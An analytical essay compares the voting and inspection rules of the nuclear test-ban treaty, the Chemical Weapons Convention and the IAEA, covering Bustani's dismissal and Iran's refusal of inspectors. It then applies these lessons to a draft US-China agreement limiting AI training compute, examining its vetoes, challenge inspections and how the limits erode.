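These numbers change if the two states in dispute are on the council. The test-ban treaty lets them join the discussion "without voting". If both are members, the accuser still needs 30 votes but can get them from only 49 states, so 20 others are enough to block the inspection. The exclusion hurts only the accuser, which loses a vote in favour, because the accused's vote against would have made no difference. The Chemical Weapons Convention also excludes both states, but there the accused loses a useful vote.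 Its supporters need 31 of the remaining 39 votes to stop the inspection, so nine states can save it.

The test-ban council's seats are divided among six regions:

| Region | Seats |
|---|---|
| Africa | 10 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 7 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 |

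Approving an inspection takes 30 votes. The three largest regions together have 29, so a country that wants an inspection needs votes from at least four regions. Any three regions voting together can block one, because blocking takes 22 votes and even the three smallest regions have exactly that many.

The test-ban voting rule changes once the inspectors are at work. They send the council a progress report within 25 days of its approval, and the inspection continues unless 26 members vote to end it, whereas 22 could have prevented it from starting by not voting for it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a new vote, with 26 in favour.

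### How the test-ban negotiators reached 30 votes

According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the United States would have preferred inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the council voted against them. The United States argued that evidence could disappear while the council debated. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel were more worried about political harassment and spying on their military sites, and wanted inspections to require approval from two thirds or three quarters of the council.

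Iran and Australia each offered a draft treaty that made inspections easier to start. Under Iran's draft, a first, limited inspection based on data from the international monitoring stations would go ahead unless three quarters of the council objected. Australia's draft was similar, but two thirds could stop the inspection. If the only evidence came from a government's own intelligence, two thirds would have to approve the inspection.

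The American government insisted that states be free to use evidence from their own satellites and other technical systems. China and Pakistan objected that only a few states had such systems, and that accepting this evidence might legitimise espionage. The chairman, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, allowed states to use technical information if they had obtained it in line with international law, which the Russians took to exclude spying. China accepted this and then concentrated on making inspections harder to approve.

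Ramaker's drafts required a simple majority of the council to start an inspection. The Americans disliked needing a vote at all but said they could accept it. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, replied that starting an inspection was a matter of substance, and the council would decide other such matters by a two-thirds majority. Britain, France, Russia and China were willing to accept three fifths. The United States refused until August 1996, when Sha said in bilateral talks that China would not sign without a change. The two governments then agreed on 30 votes.

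| Rule for approving an inspection | Votes needed out of 51 | Members who could block it by withholding their votes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, as in Ramaker's drafts | 26 | 26 |
| The final rule | 30 | 22 |
| Three fifths | 31 | 21 |
| Two thirds | 34 | 18 |
| Three quarters | 39 | 13 |

Thirty votes is halfway between a simple majority and two thirds. China had used its power to refuse the whole treaty to get a rule under which it would need the support of about twenty other states to keep inspectors out. In 1959 Moscow had wanted the power to block inspections alone. The French representative told the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, that the treaty's inspection system was "difficult to trigger".

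The easier rule for chemical weapons originated in an American proposal. In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft convention in Geneva with short-notice inspections that the inspected state could not refuse. The Soviet Union at first rejected them, but in 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it accepted the principle of such inspections, which were far more intrusive than the three visits a year Khrushchev had offered.

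### Why nobody has used the easier rule

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the nearly thirty years since the convention took effect. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that Washington and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Instead, they bombed Syrian sites a week after the attack.

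The number of votes needed to stop a challenge inspection cannot explain this reluctance. After OPCW investigators blamed Syrian government forces for chemical attacks in March 2017, the council adopted a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports. That was an unusually large majority on a divisive question, but it would still have been two votes short of stopping a challenge inspection.

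The convention's rules suggest several better explanations. The accusing state has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how it spies. The accused state may protect sensitive installations that have nothing to do with the convention, so the inspectors might not see everything. If they find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The council can also, in that case, consider making the accusing state pay part of the cost if it abused its right to request an inspection.

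Governments also had other ways to get a finding. The investigators blamed Syria without a challenge inspection, and no single state had to stake its reputation on the result. The threat of one may still have deterred some violations, but there is no good way to measure that. The test-ban rule has not been tried, because nobody can request a real inspection until the treaty enters into force. Inspectors have practised in exercises, which Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) describes.

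### The removal of José Bustani

At Geneva, all three Original Parties would have had to consent to the appointment of an Administrator. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single government a veto over who heads the OPCW. The council recommends a Director-General, and the conference of all member states appoints him for a four-year term, renewable once. He and his staff may not take instructions from any government. The article contains no procedure for dismissing him.

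In early 2002 the United States began a campaign to remove the first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, who was in his second term. It accused him of mismanagement, and Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-general after Bustani Dismissal* (2002) gives the American grounds as arrogance, incompetence and bias. The Associated Press (2002) reported that the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, had earlier praised Bustani's leadership in a personal letter.

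Bustani thought the real reason the Americans wanted him out was Iraq. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors. In a 2013 interview in the Star-Advertiser article *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, he said that his plans "caused an uproar in Washington" and that by the end of 2001 the Americans clearly wanted him gone. John Bolton, the under-secretary of state who led the campaign against him, said he had tried to persuade Bustani not to put the organization through a vote.

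One of Bolton's former deputies supported part of Bustani's account. According to an Associated Press story in the Sun Journal, he said Bolton felt that Bustani "had to go", particularly because Bustani was trying to send inspectors to Baghdad. Inspectors there might have calmed the crisis over Iraq's alleged weapons and weakened the American case for war. This is good evidence that Iraq was one of Bolton's motives, though it does not show that the complaints about management were invented.

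On 22 April 2002 a special session of the conference voted 48 to 7 to remove Bustani, with 43 abstentions. The Arms Control Association notes that many European countries, other American allies and India supported the motion. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia opposed it.

Removing Bustani required two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The 48 states in favour were 87 percent of those that voted for or against, but only 49 percent of those that took part and a third of the 145 members. Bustani would have stayed in office if 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted against, bringing the votes against to 25. If the conference had required two thirds of all its members, as the council does for its important decisions, the Americans would have needed 97 votes.

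The United States had no veto over Bustani, but it ended his term with the votes of a third of the members. It also paid 22 percent of the budget, which gave other governments a practical reason not to defy it. Dean's offer of August 1961 would have required seven of the Commission's eleven votes to remove the Administrator, so abstaining would have helped the Administrator stay in office.

Bustani challenged his dismissal before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. According to the Brazilian legal news site Migalhas, he argued that the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", was too vague and that the conference had given in to political pressure. The tribunal ruled for him in July 2003, in *Judgment No. 2232*. It called the dismissal an "unacceptable violation" of the principles protecting international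 officials, according to the Sun Journal.

The ruling itself raised a legal problem. *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that a Director-General is an employee who also has a constitutional role in the organization. An employment tribunal had purported to set aside a decision of all the member states meeting in conference. A court could protect his contract more easily than his authority. By the time of the ruling, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had replaced him, and the United States had invaded Iraq.

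Khrushchev had argued that a single official would always serve the West. Bustani was such an official, yet in 2002 the United States wanted to remove him, and Russia and China voted to keep him. The case supports Hammarskjöld's belief that an official can act against the wishes of a great power, but Bustani lost his post once the United States had organised a majority against him.

### Russia loses its seat on the OPCW council

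A state can also lose influence by failing to win a seat on the council. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves five of the 41 seats for Eastern Europe. The region's states nominate members, and the conference elects them to two-year terms. One of the five should, "as a rule", be the country with the region's most significant chemical industry. Russia long held a seat but has failed to win one four times in a row.

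In the latest vote, on 24 November 2026, Russia received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. According to the Ukrainian news site bigmir)net, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said a state that systematically violates the convention and uses banned chemicals as a weapon cannot oversee compliance with it. After Russia lost the previous year's vote, its foreign ministry called the result political and said Russia met every criterion for membership (Герцен, 2025, *Россия не вошла в исполнительный совет ОЗХО на 2026 год*).

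Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the seats, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. More than a third of 41 is at least 14. The council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so if his count is right, the bloc can together block most decisions of substance. Tarabrin also said that the bloc would lead the council and could change the convention's provisions, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. That is an exaggeration, because 14 states have only half the votes needed to adopt anything of substance.

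Without its seat, Russia cannot vote on the budget, who should be the next Director-General or how to respond to violations. It has also lost the chance to bargain inside the council, which usually works by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. The lost seat would not matter in a vote on inspecting Russia itself, because the convention bars the inspected state from voting.

Russia's argument about its chemical industry has some basis, but "as a rule" does not guarantee election. Other governments have an obvious reason not to elect a state they accuse of using the weapons. But the same votes could keep out any unpopular state indefinitely, whether or not the accusations against it were true.

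The test-ban treaty includes rules meant to prevent this. At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen by their nuclear capabilities and by criteria such as the number of monitoring stations they host, which favours the nuclear powers. Another seat in each region rotates alphabetically among the states that have waited longest, so a state that its neighbours refused to elect would eventually get a seat, though the wait might be long.

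### Who may inspect

Negotiators at Geneva argued for years about the nationality of the staff. The test-ban treaty settles much of that argument in ways that neither side proposed then. The Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections* reproduces an American government analysis of the detailed rules. The table compares those rules with the Western draft of April 1961.

| Question | Western draft, 1961 | Test-ban treaty, 1996 |
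|---|---|---|
| Who runs the monitoring stations? | In the Soviet Union, an American or a Briton with a mixed staff | The host state |
| Who may join an inspection team? | In the Soviet Union, only Americans and Britons as specialists | Nobody from the accusing or the accused state |
| Who may observe? | Soviet observers | One observer for the accuser, if the accused agrees |
| How many inspections? | An annual quota | No annual limit, but no state must accept two at once |
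| How large is the search area? | 200 or 500 square kilometres | Up to 1,000 square kilometres |

The treaty's arrangements for stations come close to what Tsarapkin proposed in 1958. It provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as the land posts the experts had recommended that year, and has the host states operate them. But the data go to a centre in Vienna, there are procedures to authenticate them, and every member state can have the raw records. Governments therefore have less need for foreign staff at the stations, since any government can compare one country's records with those from stations elsewhere.

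The negotiators abandoned the idea that rivals should inspect each other, and barred both sides' citizens from the teams. This removes the most obvious suspicion of espionage or obstruction, but it also means that the accuser must rely on people it did not choose. The accused can also refuse the accuser's observer, although the inspectors must record the refusal in their report.

The accused state also has some say over individual inspectors. Within 30 days of receiving the list of possible inspectors, a state can reject any of them for its own territory without giving a reason. It can object to someone later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and once notified of an inspection, the state cannot have anyone removed from the team. It must accept enough inspectors for an inspection to be possible, and if it rejects too many, the Director-General refers the matter to the council.

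The IAEA's rules are looser. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, which Iran has had since the 1970s, the agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there. The state can object when it receives the name or at any time afterwards, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors.

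Iran has used this right several times. It barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, shortly after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it. In 2010 it barred two more, accusing them of false reporting. In September 2023 it withdrew its consent for several others. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors in Iran.

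None of these decisions stopped inspections, and the agreement allowed Iran to object to individual inspectors. But a replacement needs years to gain the same experience with a country's enrichment plants. A state that removes the best specialists a few at a time can therefore weaken inspections considerably before anyone can show that it has impeded them.

States can also object to who works at headquarters. On the day of the OPCW vote in November 2026, UNN reported that Ukraine wanted the IAEA to cancel its appointment of a sanctioned Russian official.

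### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

The dispute over individual inspectors has since become one over whether any inspectors may visit the main sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused Grossi of helping to prepare the ground for the attack, and Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with his agency.

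A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear facilities. In September Iran said that routine inspections under such conditions were "materially impracticable" (*Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, by the state broadcaster Press TV, 2026). In October Grossi asked the Security Council for immediate access and called it "Iran's legal obligation" (*UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, Al-Monitor, 2026).

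By November his agency was asking for less. A report of 13 November urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return, though it still called verification there "critical" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not even proceed while Iran was under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

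At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy wrote in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) that Iran had still not admitted inspectors to the facilities bombed in June 2025. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

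Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country for the interruption reversed cause and effect and punished the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). EconoTimes reports that Iran also cited an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme. An inspector who knew where the uranium was could sell that information to Washington.

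Iran's security argument is stronger than the one Khrushchev made in 1961. He feared that inspectors might help an enemy choose targets. Iran has already suffered two bombing campaigns, and an exact record of where its nuclear material is could help with a third, though this does not show that IAEA inspectors passed information to the attackers. Iran's refusal to discuss monitoring also leaves the agency unable to establish what has happened to the material, which is the purpose of inspection. Iran could address the fear of leaks by proposing tighter limits on who sees the data, but its refusal has made such limits harder to arrange.

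### Protecting a minority without a veto

The test-ban treaty's voting rule protects a minority of governments that doubts an accusation, while the chemical weapons rule protects a minority that wants it investigated. Under either rule a state needs allies or sympathisers, and Moscow had not wanted to depend on them at Geneva.

For a state worried about abuse, the test-ban treaty has the better combination of safeguards: a vote that requires broad support, teams that exclude the accuser's citizens, and a right to reject inspectors in advance. None of these lets a single state stop an approved inspection. But a true accusation could fail because too many governments preferred not to take sides.

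The chemical weapons rule is better for catching a violator, but it has not made governments willing to accuse one another. Their fights over control of the OPCW have been about whether Bustani kept his job and whether Russia kept its seat. Dismissing a chief executive should at least require a majority of all members, so that a minority cannot remove him when others abstain. The rotating seat would be worth copying for any council that has to judge its own members.

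Voting rules cannot force a state to admit inspectors. Iran has no veto in the IAEA, and the Board ruled against it, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for 17 months. Refusing entry differs from using a legal veto because other states can call the refusal a breach and impose penalties. That threat is weaker against a country already under sanctions and bombardment, and it would be weaker still against a state powerful enough to ignore the penalties.

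## A draft AI agreement with American and Chinese vetoes

China and the United States are both powerful enough to ignore such penalties, and most frontier AI development takes place there. An AI inspectorate could therefore do little without the consent of both governments, which so far have agreed only to talk.

### What governments have set up

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House used President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The two governments planned the next exchange for November.

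The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on one principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

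China has also founded its own international body. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, and it is outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's summary of the founding agreement, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), mentions no inspections.

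The UN General Assembly created two more bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325: a panel of 40 scientists and other experts who assess research on AI, and a regular dialogue in which governments discuss policy.

Experts on the UN panel can report what researchers know about a danger, and diplomats can discuss it, but none of these bodies can send inspectors into a data centre to check what its owner is doing. Beijing favours international cooperation on AI more openly than Washington does, but it might not admit foreign inspectors.

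### The draft and its limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a detailed agreement that provides for inspectors, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that studies the risks of advanced AI. They fear that superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. Their agreement would stop everyone from building it until someone could do so safely, which they think might take decades. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign, and they call their numbers guesses.

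The main limits apply to the amount of arithmetic a computer performs while training a model, measured in floating-point operations.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The member state where the run takes place reports it in advance, with its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing. |
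| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |

Sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic but optimistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any larger cluster in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it continuously. The draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict even by 2025 standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many to train its V3 model.

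The draft also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Without that ban, developers could keep improving their models while staying within the limits.

### Who decides

Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspected secret sites. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body keeps the register of chips, develops ways to monitor them and proposes changes to the limits. A single Director-General runs it for a four-year term, renewable once. The Council appoints and can recall the Director-General.

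Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. This differs slightly from the consensus rule, because the technical body's decisions stand until the United States or China objects, while the Council can't act until both agree. A government could therefore block an inspection by not answering, but would have to object openly to overturn a technical ruling.

| Decision | If Washington and Beijing disagree |
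|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | No inspection takes place. |
| Finding that a state broke the agreement | The Council makes no finding. |
| Allowing a training run between the two limits | The run does not start. |
| Transferring chip-making equipment to another member state | The transfer does not happen. |
| Changing a limit | The old limit stays, or returns after 30 days. |
| Adopting a budget | There is no new budget. |
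| Recalling the Director-General | He stays until his term ends. |
| Amending the agreement | The old text stays. |

If American and Chinese inspectors cannot agree on a training run, nobody trains the model, which suits an agreement meant to slow AI down. But a disagreement between the two governments over an inspection would keep inspectors out of the suspected site.

The budget rule is close to what Moscow wanted at Geneva. Council members would pay for the organization and would have to agree on how much, so either power could leave it short of money. The Director-General would be safer from dismissal than Bustani was at the OPCW, because neither power alone could remove him. But a power that disliked him could veto his decisions one after another.

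### A suspected data centre in China

Suppose satellite images and a defector's account suggest that a warehouse in western China holds several thousand undeclared AI chips. Analysts at the technical body think someone may be using them for a banned training run, and the Director-General wants to send inspectors.

If China had declared the site, inspectors would already have continuous access to it, and nobody would need the Council's permission for a visit. China could veto a new method of monitoring but could not lawfully send the inspectors home. An undeclared site falls under Article X, on "challenge inspections":

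1. The technical body's information division sends its analysis to the Council. It cannot order the inspection itself.
2. The United States may also ask China for an explanation. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it.
3. The Council decides by consensus. If the American member votes yes and the Chinese member votes no, the procedure ends there.
4. If both agree, China must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another country may watch it and search people and vehicles as they leave.
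5. China and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The draft does not explain whose approval is needed, apart from China's, if the technical body started the case itself.

The draft does not require a Council member to recuse itself when the suspected site is on its own territory, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention denies the accused state a vote.

The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, the number the United States wanted for the Soviet Union in 1960. At Geneva, a valid request within the quota would have led to an inspection without a vote. Under the draft, however, 20 is only a maximum, and China could keep the actual number at zero.

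The same rules would protect a suspected data centre in Nevada. The government of a third country such as Brazil would have no vote, but it would need only one ally on the Council to protect a data centre there. Washington, for example, could protect an ally's data centre just as it could its own.

Once China had refused, the United States would still have several options. The technical body would have to give the United States all its information, unfiltered. American intelligence agencies could keep watching the warehouse, and China would have promised not to interfere with satellites or hide activities from them. The United States could also offer asylum to witnesses.

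Washington could also retaliate with its own vetoes. Every Chinese training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need an American inspector's signature, and the draft does not list the grounds for refusal. Washington could withhold all these signatures until Beijing opened the warehouse. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this tactic, but their text seems to allow it, and it would pressure China without violence.

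Article XII goes much further, allowing any member to take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that a state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The member should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, though China could veto a resolution there too. It must use no more force than necessary and explain itself publicly, but it does not need the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the United States could block any finding against itself.

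Other members would also promise not to retaliate against such a measured action, but a nuclear power is unlikely to keep that promise if bombs fall on its own territory.

China's refusal would tell the Americans something, but less than they needed to know. Suppose they had put the chance of a secret training run at 10 percent. Suppose also that a guilty government would refuse inspectors 95 percent of the time, and an innocent one 30 percent of the time because it had military secrets nearby. The chance of a violation after a refusal would be

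0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.26

These figures are only illustrative, but if they were right, the suspicion would still be wrong about three times in four. An inspection could resolve most of that doubt within days. If China could veto the inspection, an American president would have to choose between living with the doubt and acting on the suspicion.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for Protective Actions. The precedent is not encouraging, because Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since.

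### Two members and no neutral

The American draft gives vetoes to only two powers and, unlike the Administrative Council of 1961, has no neutral member. The vetoes apply mainly in the council, which sits above the executive. The Director-General could order equipment, assign staff and manage the register without asking anyone first, so long as neither power objected.

The two plans also differ in access to information. A Soviet administrator could have delayed the release of data from Vienna. Under the draft, both powers receive everything the technical body has, and each also runs its own verification effort. This is fairly close to Tsarapkin's original idea of two adversaries watching each other.

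Under the unanimity rule of 1961, a neutral member could not have broken a deadlock and would have added one more veto. But it could have suggested compromises, and its vote would have shown other governments which side an outsider found more convincing. When a council of only the United States and China splits, other governments learn only that the two disagree. Such a council would also have to add members before it could adopt majority voting, because a majority of two members is both of them.

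Each new member with a veto would make agreement harder. If every member independently approved nine out of ten justified inspections, a council of two would approve 81 percent of them, a council of three 73 percent and a council of five 59 percent. In practice allies would tend to vote together, so the decline would probably be less steep.

McCloy complained that the Soviet plan ruled out independent inspection. His complaint applies fully to the draft's challenge inspections, but much less to declared data centres, where inspectors are already on site and no one has to vote to let them in.

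### Control over the limits

Unlike a limit on the size of nuclear test explosions, which means much the same thing from one decade to the next, a limit on training operations becomes less strict over time because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued and the limit stayed the same, permitted training runs would produce steadily more powerful models.

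| Years after signing | Operations that a run at the 10²⁴ limit would equal with the original methods | Limit needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

After about 4.2 years, a developer could match the original banned level with 10²² operations, too few to require reporting. Sixteen H100s could finish that run in a week. The ban on research should slow this progress, but Scher and colleagues expect some to continue. They also note that progress can come in jumps, citing an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

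This makes the veto over revisions more important. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. It does, but a government that wanted more capable models would not have to propose higher limits. It could veto every reduction and wait for better methods to make models more capable within the existing limits.

The Director-General can get round this only when inaction would pose a security risk. He can then change a limit immediately for 30 days, after which both governments must approve the change. But the draft gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies, so China or the United States might claim the right to cancel the change on the first day. The draft also does not settle whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on day 31. If he could,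 he could keep a limit in force against the wishes of both powers, at least until they agreed to recall him.

Recent figures from the companies suggest that a council would have to revise the limits often. In early December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, published data on its models. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. A reply notes that the statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026.

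The agreement would still ban a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is a hundred times larger than the draft allows. But if efficiency tripled each year, developers could match such a run within the 10²⁴ limit in another 4.2 years, or early in 2031. backslashN worries that computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to build dangerous models. The draft guards against this better than most plans because it monitors even small clusters and restricts research, but its limits would have to be lowered regularly to keep working.

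The threefold estimate may also be too low for 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's published data on its models' "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. Developers can reduce loss with more computing power as well as better methods, so nobody can convert this directly into a new schedule of limits. But a council that reviewed the limits only once a year could fall badly behind.

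Governments would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

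Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. A limit on loss alone would have treated them as equals. Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text than its capability would suggest. They still think limits on loss would be useful, though less so than other ways of slowing development.

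Counting operations avoids the first problem, because the draft includes reinforcement learning in the count, but it doesn't account for better methods. Developers could therefore get around each measure in a different way, and a council might need to switch measures as developers learned to exploit the one in use. Under the draft, a change that large would probably require an amendment, which both governments would have to accept.

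Pachocki's plan needs no council because each company would adopt the limits itself. Governments couldn't veto a change, but there would also be no inspector to check whether the companies followed the limits.

### The case for the vetoes and the objections

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for their design. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and powerful states will join only if the terms fit their security and economic interests. A small council can change the rules faster than a large one, and the technical body can act quickly because its decisions take effect unless a member vetoes them. Each power will also want to rely on its own intelligence, and under the draft both give up as little independence as possible.

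The first reason is the strongest. Neither government is likely to let the other, or a committee of smaller states, send inspectors into its military laboratories at will, and a draft that ignored this would probably never become a treaty. The argument about speed is weaker, because two members can decide quickly only when they agree.

The draft's main flaw is that either power can lawfully block a challenge inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues call these inspections a critical function of the agreement, because each power would otherwise fear that the other was cheating. They write that they modelled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention lets an inspection go ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The draft requires every member to agree, so the threat of inspection is not very credible.

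They could reply that intelligence gathering, informers and Protective Actions together are the real deterrent. This may be enough for a large data centre. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, which use a great deal of power, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. Inspectors are needed most at sites that are hard to detect from outside, so the veto does the most harm there.

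Other states have a separate objection. The Council could amend the agreement without their votes, and they could only make recommendations. A state could withdraw, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The draft would begin with two countries in control, whereas the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said at the launch of China's new organization in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

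Some excluded states would have bargaining power. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues allow for more Council members, but the United States and China would have to agree on each one, and each would gain a veto. They also allow for meetings with selected outsiders, and suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections through a special arrangement, as it does for nuclear material.

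### Two designs without a veto

The first alternative would be to keep the convention's voting rule as well as its name for the inspections. On a council of 15 states that included the United States and China, an inspection would go ahead unless three quarters of the whole council, or 12 members, voted to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused could vote. If Washington accused Beijing, 13 members would remain, and the inspection would go ahead if any two of them declined to vote against it.

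This rule would make a secret data centre much harder to protect from inspection. It would also make a malicious request hard to stop, so the annual limit of 20 would matter more. China would probably resist the rule, because it would let two other governments send inspectors to Chinese territory and so protect China far less than the 30-vote rule it won in the test-ban treaty. Trump's opposition to global regulation suggests his government would not welcome it either.

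The second alternative would leave the Council with two members but take this decision away from it. Each power could order up to 20 inspections a year on the other's territory, without a vote. Khrushchev proposed much the same thing in 1959. American and Soviet negotiators later chose not to use a council in their missile treaties, the INF Treaty of 1987 and START I of 1991. As Scher and colleagues note, those treaties made each side responsible for checking the other, and inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I. The comparison is imperfect because the INF inspectors went to designated missile sites, whereas an AI inspector might need to enter an unmarked warehouse.

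The quota looks more promising for an agreement led by two rivals. Each government would give up its power to protect its own secret sites but gain access to the other's, and neither would have to trust the votes of third countries. The main drawback would be the risk of espionage, since 20 visits a year could include many military sites. The draft's rule on choosing inspectors would also have to change, because China could otherwise stop a visit by rejecting everyone the Americans proposed.

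## Inspecting AI data centres: whose inspectors and whose instruments

Once inspectors are inside a data centre, what they find depends on what the host government lets them see and on who built their instruments. A government that had lost its veto over inspections could try to regain control by limiting what inspectors see or by influencing who builds the instruments.

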